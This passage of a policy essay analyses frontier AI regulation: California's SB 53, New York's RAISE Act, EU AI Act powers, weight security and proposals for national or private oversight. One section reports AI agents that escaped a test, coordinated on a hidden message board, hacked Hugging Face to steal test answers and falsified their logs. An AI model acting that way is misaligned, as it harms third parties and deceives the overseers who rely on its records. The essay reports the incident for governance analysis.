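Under both laws, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its unreleased models from theft. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside testers took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, including unreleased ones.

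Under these laws, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause about $1 billion in damage. Companies must report harm on that scale when it happens. They must also report deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed these protections. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's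 general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53.

The California and New York laws both exclude risks from lawful federal government activity. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. State officials therefore have little power over military work, where the federal government and the companies may be closest.

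### The hack that California's law did not cover

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

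Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That reading is defensible, but others are possible. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, unless the developer was running a test designed to produce such deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking rather than deception, and falsifying logs looks like deception. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it is debatable whether stealing test answers does. The developer judges this first, since it decides whether to send a report.

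The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If the legislator responsible for overseeing the law could not tell, the published documents did not contain enough information for her to judge compliance.

The public first learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it had invited, including the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, though it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Like the government's voluntary testers, they could see only what the company chose to show them.

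In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for information without needing an invitation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, arguing that weak safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accused OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety.

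California benefits greatly from its AI industry, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI, one of the industry's best-known companies. This is strong evidence against the objection's last premise, that a state with an interest in a company's success will not oppose it. Bonta can investigate a company's conduct and ask a court to stop it. Neither OpenAI nor the president can dismiss him for suing, because California's voters elect the attorney general.

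The case shows that an independent prosecutor can act as a check on an AI company, but SB 53 had little to do with it. The law did not require the report that would have alerted the state to the hack, and public nuisance is a much older legal claim.

### Repairs that would bring officials closer

Californian legislators responded with bills that would involve the state and outside inspectors more closely in the companies' work. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a plan to place independent safety auditors inside frontier developers. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) examines two bills from 7 December. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. SB 27 is far more aggressive and would limit the computing power developers use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and possibly cap how fast models improve. CBS News' *California AG, state senator,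 introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta is one of the backers of a bill to impose such "speed limits".

Auditors inside a company would learn much more than officials who read its reports. But they would also work with its engineers every day and rely on them for explanations, as the FAA relied on Boeing's employees. The auditors would be more independent than Boeing's employees were because they would have a separate employer, especially if the company could not choose or dismiss them.

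SB 27 would change the relationship more. Officials would decide how the speed limits change over time, and each decision could be worth billions of dollars to a developer. Companies would have a strong reason to seek officials' favour, whereas they have little reason to when a law only requires them to publish a document. Mowshowitz supports the bill because he thinks rapid progress makes inaction riskier than bad regulation. He may be right, but the bill would remove much of the distance between the state and industry that makes SB 53 a good reply to the fusion objection.

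SB 53's supporters chose to start with disclosure, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar law in Illinois, offers a reason for doing so. It argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no emergency response. A company that reported an alarming model on time would comply with the incident rule, and SB 53 would give California's emergency services office no power to stop the model's release.

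### Who can use the disclosures

Published frameworks let customers, journalists and competitors compare companies' promises. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can be fined for a misleading document alone. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, along with employees' reports and assessments of internal risks. The emergency office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. It may pass reports to legislators and other agencies, but outsiders cannot check whether it responded well to a particular company. Companies may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they explain why.

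Officials still need expertise to judge what they receive. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, acknowledges that the companies hold much of it. Of the people who worked on the study, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the working group behind the law, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen has since joined the emergency office that receives the incident reports. Even a law that keeps officials at a distance from the companies therefore draws on the same small group of specialists. But reading a safety framework takes less inside knowledge than testing an unreleased model, and an official who misreads one loses no access.

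### The companies' part in writing the rules

SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. After the veto, Newsom set up the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 largely follows.

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. The bill also became weaker as it passed through the legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the attorney general lost a proposed power to update the law's key definitions. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Anthropic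 supported the bill.

New York's law developed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had it amended to align with California's law, but New York kept a shorter reporting deadline and gave its Department of Financial Services power to write further rules.

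Companies also influence the rules after they become law, because SB 53 mostly leaves them to set their own standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Companies have a reason to promise less, because skipping a demanding test breaks the law if they promised to run it but may not otherwise.

This kind of lobbying is closer to regulatory capture than to fusion, because the states gained no new power by weakening their laws. The capture also looks weak in Carpenter and Moss's terms. The public would have been safer with stronger laws, but it is still better off with published frameworks and a ban on false statements than with neither.

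New York's RAISE Act creates one new tie between the state and industry by requiring large developers to share the cost of administering it. The charge gives the office some financial independence from both the companies and the state budget. Payment is compulsory, and a company that doesn't pay owes the money plus $1,000 a day, so the office has less reason to please companies than it would if it depended on their donations.

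### A fine beside a quarter's revenue

In February 2026 Anthropic reported sales running at $14 billion a year, or $3.5 billion a quarter. California's largest fine for one violation would have been

$1 million ÷ $3.5 billion ≈ 0.03 per cent

of that quarter's revenue. At that rate the company took in $1 million in less than 40 minutes, and its sales have since grown, so the share is now smaller. For a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, the same fine would be 0.8 per cent of an average quarter.

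A fine this small will not persuade a large developer to delay an important model. The attorney general could pursue several violations at once, but the fines for 35 would have totalled only 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. The law must therefore influence developers mainly in other ways. A company could lose customers if a court found that it had lied about safety, and private plaintiffs could use its published promises as evidence in their own lawsuits.

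The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual revenue, which is 12 per cent of an average quarter's revenue. For Anthropic, at February's revenue rate, that would be $420 million, enough to matter to its managers and shareholders.

### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. States with laws that the Commerce Department considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

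Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement in July that federal rules could displace conflicting state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel a state law. These federal measures are not statutes, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law.

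Pressure from Washington can still work without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI Act in court. The act was a broader law that mainly covered uses of AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law. This is better evidence for fusion than anything in the Californian law itself, because a federal department and an AI company worked towards the same result. It also shows where the objection applies, because they were opposing regulation and the proposed regulator, Colorado, was on the other side.

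Congress could limit what states require of AI developers. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed keeping stronger state laws and overriding only weaker ones. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that a Democratic-controlled Congress could produce a federal standard from January 2027.

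The choice between one regulator and several matters for the fusion objection because several are harder to win over. A company that persuades the White House still has to deal with attorneys general in California and New York. A single federal regulator would be more convenient for companies, but if it became too close to them, no state could make up for its leniency.

### The EU's power to inspect models

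The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The duties took effect in August 2025 and most of the enforcement powers a year later, on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before the duties began into line. The Commission can act in four ways:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
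2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access.

These powers address the problem of voluntary access better than any in Britain or the United States. A developer cannot lawfully retaliate for a damaging finding by withholding its next model from the AI Office's evaluators. Of the bodies that oversee frontier models in democracies, the Commission comes closest on paper to being a check on developers, since it can both find out what a company does and keep its models off the EU market. Developers can challenge its decisions before the EU's courts.

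How the Commission will use these powers is less certain. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding, innovation and other policy rather than model safety. It relies on outsiders for much of the technical work. The Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can alert the Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate models. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for help assessing risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Britain's institute has an annual budget several times that size.

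Outside evaluators can reduce the Office's dependence on developers only if they do not rely on the same companies for work. There are few qualified testers, and many of them also want contracts from OpenAI or Google.

The AI Office also has something close to a dual mandate, because it promotes innovation as well as enforcing the Act. It belongs to the Commission, which wants Europe to build a stronger AI industry and funds computing centres to support it. Commissioners may therefore hesitate to withdraw a model that European companies use, even when they have a clear legal right to do so.

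### How companies and critics shaped the Code of Practice

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, so the Commission organised a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, to explain how they could meet those duties. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the writing and published three drafts before the final text of July 2025.

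Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access to the drafting process. The Commission had invited developers to separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while most campaigners were limited to large online meetings and written comments. The workshops had a practical purpose, since developers knew what their systems could do and would have to carry out the rules. The objection's first premise therefore applied even to the drafting of a law meant to keep companies at arm's length.

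The final code suggests that this access had some effect but did not give the companies control. An early draft treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that developers had to address. The final safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination is not one of them. But the code does require developers of the most capable models to give the AI Office detailed safety reports and, in many cases, to use outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused, which suggests that the industry did not simply write the code for itself.

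The Commission also promised that during the first year it would not treat signatories as breaking their commitments if they did not carry them all out immediately, and it encouraged them to work closely with the AI Office. This probably made compliance easier, but it also gave officials and companies a year of informal contact before fines became possible.

### Regulating companies instead of models

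The Californian and European laws rely partly on how much computing power was used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that this is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini was a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it spent more time reasoning before it answered. A company can also create risks that no test of a single model would reveal, for example by failing to protect a secret training method or by running many small models together.

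Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies. In their example, the law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It could require regular reports on new capabilities and precautions, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated product counted as a new model. They don't commit to particular duties, but list possibilities ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They concede that their approach could miss dangerous models from smaller developers.

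SB 53 already bases some of its rules on the company rather than the model. The law applies to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, but its heaviest duties fall only on those with high revenue and cover their security, internal governance and internal use of models.

Whether this approach would bring regulators and companies closer depends mainly on the duties it imposes. It could loosen the relationship if companies only had to disclose information, because officials can check a company's spending without understanding its models, and companies that report on fixed dates do not have to ask for approval before a launch. Constant inspection would bring the two sides closer, since the same officials would deal with the same few companies for years and examine almost everything they did.

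Banking, one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedents, gives some reason for caution. American supervisors regulate large banks as companies and have long stationed examiners inside them. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found that New York Fed staff had been too deferential to the banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a law on frontier AI to cover only five to ten American firms, so an AI inspector who fell out with one of them would have few others to move to.

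## Proposals to join government and AI labs for the sake of safety

California can fine a developer for a false safety plan, but a fine would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the developer's model. Some specialists in AI security therefore think that safety requires governments and AI companies to work closely together. If they are right, critics who want to avoid fusion by keeping the state away from the companies would leave the public exposed to some serious dangers.

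Safety involves several jobs, however. A government that has to work with a company on one job does not have to work with it on every job, or use the same officials for each.

### What each job requires

| Job | Does it need the state? | Does it need a standing partnership? | Must the regulator be the partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from foreign spies | Probably, at the highest level of security | Yes, to vet staff and test defences | No |
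| Sharing classified threat information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing for weapons-related abilities | Yes, where the knowledge is secret | It needs regular access, which a law could guarantee | No, but the regulator must see the results |
| Coordinating in an emergency | Mostly | It needs plans and rehearsals | No, but the regulator must be able to give orders |
| Slowing or stopping a project | Yes, if the company refuses | No | The regulator should decide, and is freer to do so if it is not a partner |

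The simplest argument for a partnership is that only governments have classified warnings about threats. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest giving security clearances to some company staff, or rewriting secret reports so that they describe the threat without revealing the source. Clearances allow fuller discussion, but a cleared employee can't pass the warning on to most colleagues. People interviewed for the study complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant and came from too many agencies. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single contact agency, and think the NSA or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, may suit intelligence work better than the Commerce Department's testing centre.

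Testing AI models for weapons knowledge requires the state because a company cannot check a model's answers against nuclear secrets it is not allowed to see. Governments and companies have to stay in contact because each new model needs new tests, and the testers need good access. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests counting an hour of testing through a model's public interface as a fifth of an hour with full access to its internals. Existing testing agreements rely on companies to grant such access voluntarily, but the EU's power to inspect models shows that a legislature can make it compulsory.

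Emergencies are harder to manage from a distance. If one trick defeated the safeguards of three companies' models in the same week, each company might see only its own case. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse to collect such reports and pass them to specialist groups, which would have agreed in advance on first steps such as cutting a system off from the network. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that competitors who exchange safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need an intermediary. A private body could do some of this work.

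To stop a project, a government needs legal power more than a close relationship with the lab, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed in June 2026. A close relationship is more likely to make stopping a project harder, because an agency that has come to rely on a model has more to lose by stopping it.

### Growing control without ownership

Full nationalisation of the leading developers would be slow and expensive. Some belong to corporations worth more than a trillion dollars, whose shareholders would fight it in court. Since 2024, some forecasters have therefore expected "soft nationalisation", in which the government gains control step by step without buying the companies. It might station officials inside them or require its approval for large training runs. (R Street uses the same term for cases where the state takes shares or profits.) The forecasters mostly predict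 such control rather than recommend it, but some want safety advocates to influence how it develops.

The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that soft nationalisation had begun. It expected the government to demand information first, then set conditions on training and release, and later bring developers into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. Government ownership would come last, if at all, probably after a crisis such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large training run that officials discovered too late. The Review also thought that when Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public, the company conceded the main argument for state control, which is that some models are too dangerous to launch like ordinary products.

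Events have fitted this forecast fairly well, but not in the expected order. Claude was already in classified use before officials began delaying releases. The closeness between government and labs grew out of security fears while Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so critics cannot blame an AI regulator for it. But supporters cannot show that it led to careful decisions. The Cairo Review describes officials, developers and cloud companies improvising a process during the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider, helped start that dispute with a warning. The Review suggests that cloud providers may become something like regulators, although nobody has given them that role or made them answerable to the public for it.

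### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. RAND (2024) estimated that someone with the weights of a leading model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security:

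1. Level 1 stops amateurs.
2. Level 2 stops most professional hackers looking for an easy target.
3. Level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
4. Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hackers.
5. Level 5 stops most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was impossible to reach at the time, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some believed the measures for level 3 would keep everyone out, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers.

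Developers can do much of the work themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of rules for level 5 by members of a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. A former cybersecurity director of the NSA and senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. Under its rules, a company would keep its most important models on a network with no outside connection, hold each copy of the weights inside a single facility, and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the protected area.

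A speed limit of this kind can be very effective. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the connection out of the protected area carries at most 1 million bits a second. Copying the weights would take

16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days,

even for a thief who had beaten every other defence. The company would have half a year to notice.

Checking staff is harder for a private company because it cannot see intelligence files on applicants. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting as the nearest a company can come to government clearances, but leave open whether that is enough. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers how to protect research ideas as well as weights, also suggests that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. IFP, a Washington think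 tank, has published a proposal for a national programme to reach level 5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) contains a design for buildings where trained models could run at that level.

The need to protect model weights is a good reason for government and AI labs to work closely together, but only on security. Officials would vet employees, test the company's defences by attacking them, and pass on warnings, none of which requires a say over which models the company releases. Mitch and colleagues compare the vetting to existing government checks on transport workers, which do not fuse airlines with the state. Vetting would still give officials a new way to hurt a company, since they could withdraw its engineers' clearances during an unrelated dispute.

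### A partnership with America's allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies share the cost of enormous data centres and train frontier models there together. Belfield's precedent is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under an American-led programme that allies such as Britain, Canada and Norway help pay for. Countries in the programme's higher tiers paid more and got more of the technology. The AI partners would begin with a pilot project, expand it if it went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

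Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The national project comes first for security but last for preventing misuse, keeping the peace and avoiding a race with rivals. The allied project comes second for security, last for feasibility and first for everything else. The ranks add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the other two, where lower is better. The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and adding them gives feasibility the same weight as every other quality.

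The allied project ranks well on preventing misuse because several governments would share its decisions, so a leader who wanted to abuse the technology would need the others' agreement. Belfield also describes chips that would start a training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, which would give each a veto. The veto would let the partners check one another, but it would do less to protect people outside the project, because every government with a veto would also have put money and prestige into the project's success. Once the partnership had absorbed its rivals, the governments that regulated frontier AI would also be building it, which is the same conflict Congress tried to end when it divided the Atomic Energy Commission.

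Belfield admits that the plan may not be feasible, and it looks less feasible now. In September 2026 the White House tried to delay Britain's tests of new American models, so it is unlikely to give Britain a veto over training them.

### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a national AI project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to have some form of project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He compared the project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, though he thought companies might join through contracts or joint ventures rather than being seized.

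The dates in Aschenbrenner's forecast have not yet passed. At the end of 2026, the leading American developers are still private and competing with one another. Security officials have become as important in AI policy as he predicted, but they have influenced the companies separately instead of merging them. The Cairo Review sees an early sign of contingency planning in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" of superintelligent AI.

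Supporters of a single project think it would be easier to guard and would end the race among American companies, which could leave more time for safety work. Both benefits are uncertain, because a government that could protect one developer at security level 5 could probably protect two or three, and a national project would still be racing China.

The case against merging the projects is that it would concentrate power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research group Forethought, tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good for this reason, though it calls the overall balance very unclear. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.) *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also from Forethought, explains the danger in more detail. Anyone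 who seizes a government now needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would make their cooperation unnecessary, especially if only a small group had access to the best systems, as would be the case with a single project.

Objectors concede that spreading development across several competing projects may make it harder to keep safety standards high. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, includes this point. Forethought has published work on both sides. Its *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project shared by several countries. Its *AGI and World Government* argues that if whoever first builds AGI ends up with something like a world government, a temporary coalition of democracies would be a better builder than a company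 or a single state. Another compromise would give one closely monitored project the first and most expensive stage of training, and leave companies to compete in turning the result into products.

Nobody can test these arguments against experience, because no government has run such a project with AI this capable. The effect on oversight is easier to judge. The state would build the models, use them and decide whether they were safe, with no outside developer of similar skill to contradict it. Of all these plans, a national project comes closest to deliberately fusing the state and the industry.

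### Private regulators in competition

Dean Ball proposes that private bodies, rather than government, handle most of the contact with companies. The government would authorise several such bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and Ball expects them to adapt faster than a central regulator could.

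Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026) updates their earlier proposal for private regulators. The proposal is stricter than Ball's because companies would have to take part. The government would license the regulators and audit their results. Clark's company, Anthropic, would be among those regulated.

Either plan would make officials less dependent on the developers from day to day, which answers part of the fusion objection. But the private bodies could become dependent instead, because the firms they judge also pay them. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among these bodies, but the small number of frontier companies makes the problem hard to solve.

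Suppose a certifier has *n* clients, each worth *V* to it in future fees, and finds a serious fault at one of them. If it refuses the certificate, the client leaves with probability *q*, so the expected loss is *qV*. If it grants the certificate, the government discovers this with probability *d* and takes away its licence, which costs it all its clients. The expected loss is then *dnV*. Leniency pays when

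*qV* > *dnV*, or *d* < *q*/*n*.

If a certifier has 20 clients and an offended client has a 50 per cent chance of leaving, the government needs to catch just over one lenient decision in 40 to make honesty the better choice. If the certifier has only one client, the government has to catch more than half. Most certifiers would have only one client if five frontier developers divided their business among four or five of them, so competition would make leniency more tempting in this industry. The government could largely remove the temptation by assigning certifiers to companies, which would bring *q* close to zero, but it would also give up much of the competition that Ball wants.

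Ball's plan would also, in many cases, stop people harmed by a certified model's misuse from suing its developer. In those cases the public would lose the use of a court, which is independent of both the company and the certifier.

### Guarding against the regulator

Most proposals for AI oversight include some defence against influence by companies. Mehta also treats the regulator as a possible threat. The plan borrows from the Basel rules, which make banks hold more capital when they take more risk, and it covers the models that developers use internally. A government coordinator would score each model partly by

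compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the computing power used to train the model, *A* is how independently it can act and *R* is how many users and other systems it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. If a company doubles a model's reach without changing the model, the score doubles too, and the company has to do more testing or accept tighter controls.

Mehta fears that a coordinator with this information and power might spy on companies' capabilities in the name of safety, force them to help intelligence services, or punish those that had lost political favour. Even a well-run voluntary system might later pass to a hostile government. Mehta would therefore limit by law what officials may do with the reports and keep model weights and users' data out of them. Courts could review important decisions, a mixed board would oversee the coordinator, and the system would end unless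 the legislature renewed it.

Some of these protections against the state would help companies influence the coordinator. Developers would have seats on the board and could lobby for weaker rules at each renewal vote. Mehta would also send the reports to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which is a poor choice. Mehta admits that the bureau has no mandate for this yet, and a company that remembered the export controls on Anthropic might hesitate to report a flaw to it.

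### Separating the security partner from the regulator

A middle position would give security cooperation to one public body and oversight to another. Mitch and colleagues describe most of the necessary parts, but as alternatives rather than a single design. In one of their models, a regulator inspects developers, receives incident reports, protects whistleblowers and can suspend a company's operations. Its fines for the worst violations start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continues. In another, agencies such as the NSA and CISA offer companies warnings, staff checks and simulated attacks on a voluntary basis. A government could adopt both, so that the officials who need a company's trust would not also decide whether it can release a model.

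The difficulty comes when the security partner learns something the regulator does not know. Suppose an NSA team is helping a developer protect an unreleased model, and an engineer mentions that the model has given accurate, detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer has not told the regulator, and plans to release the model in three weeks with a safeguard that it believes will hold.

If the team keeps a promise of confidentiality, separation has made the public less safe than a single agency would have, because the officials who could stop the release don't learn of a danger that others in government know about. If the team has to pass on everything it hears, companies will tell it less, and their weights will be easier to steal.

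A narrower rule would work better. The law could list a few dangers that the partner must report, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. The company would have 48 hours to report a danger before the partner does. An honest company loses little by talking to the partner if the law already requires it to tell the regulator about these dangers. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has a similar exception and passes on reports of accidents and crimes.

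The rule would not catch a company determined to hide the danger, because the company could hide it from the partner too. To catch such a company, the regulator needs its own tests and a safe way for employees to contact it. It also needs some staff with security clearances, since the partner's warning may be secret, and it should check the warning before acting on it.

The partner may have reasons to stay silent, especially if it is the NSA and wants to keep using the model. An inspector outside the agency would have to review the agency's decisions not to report. Even then, the partner and the regulator would both answer to a president who could tell the partner to keep quiet and the regulator to approve the release. The law could guard against that by sending the partner's warning to a congressional committee and the regulator at the same time.
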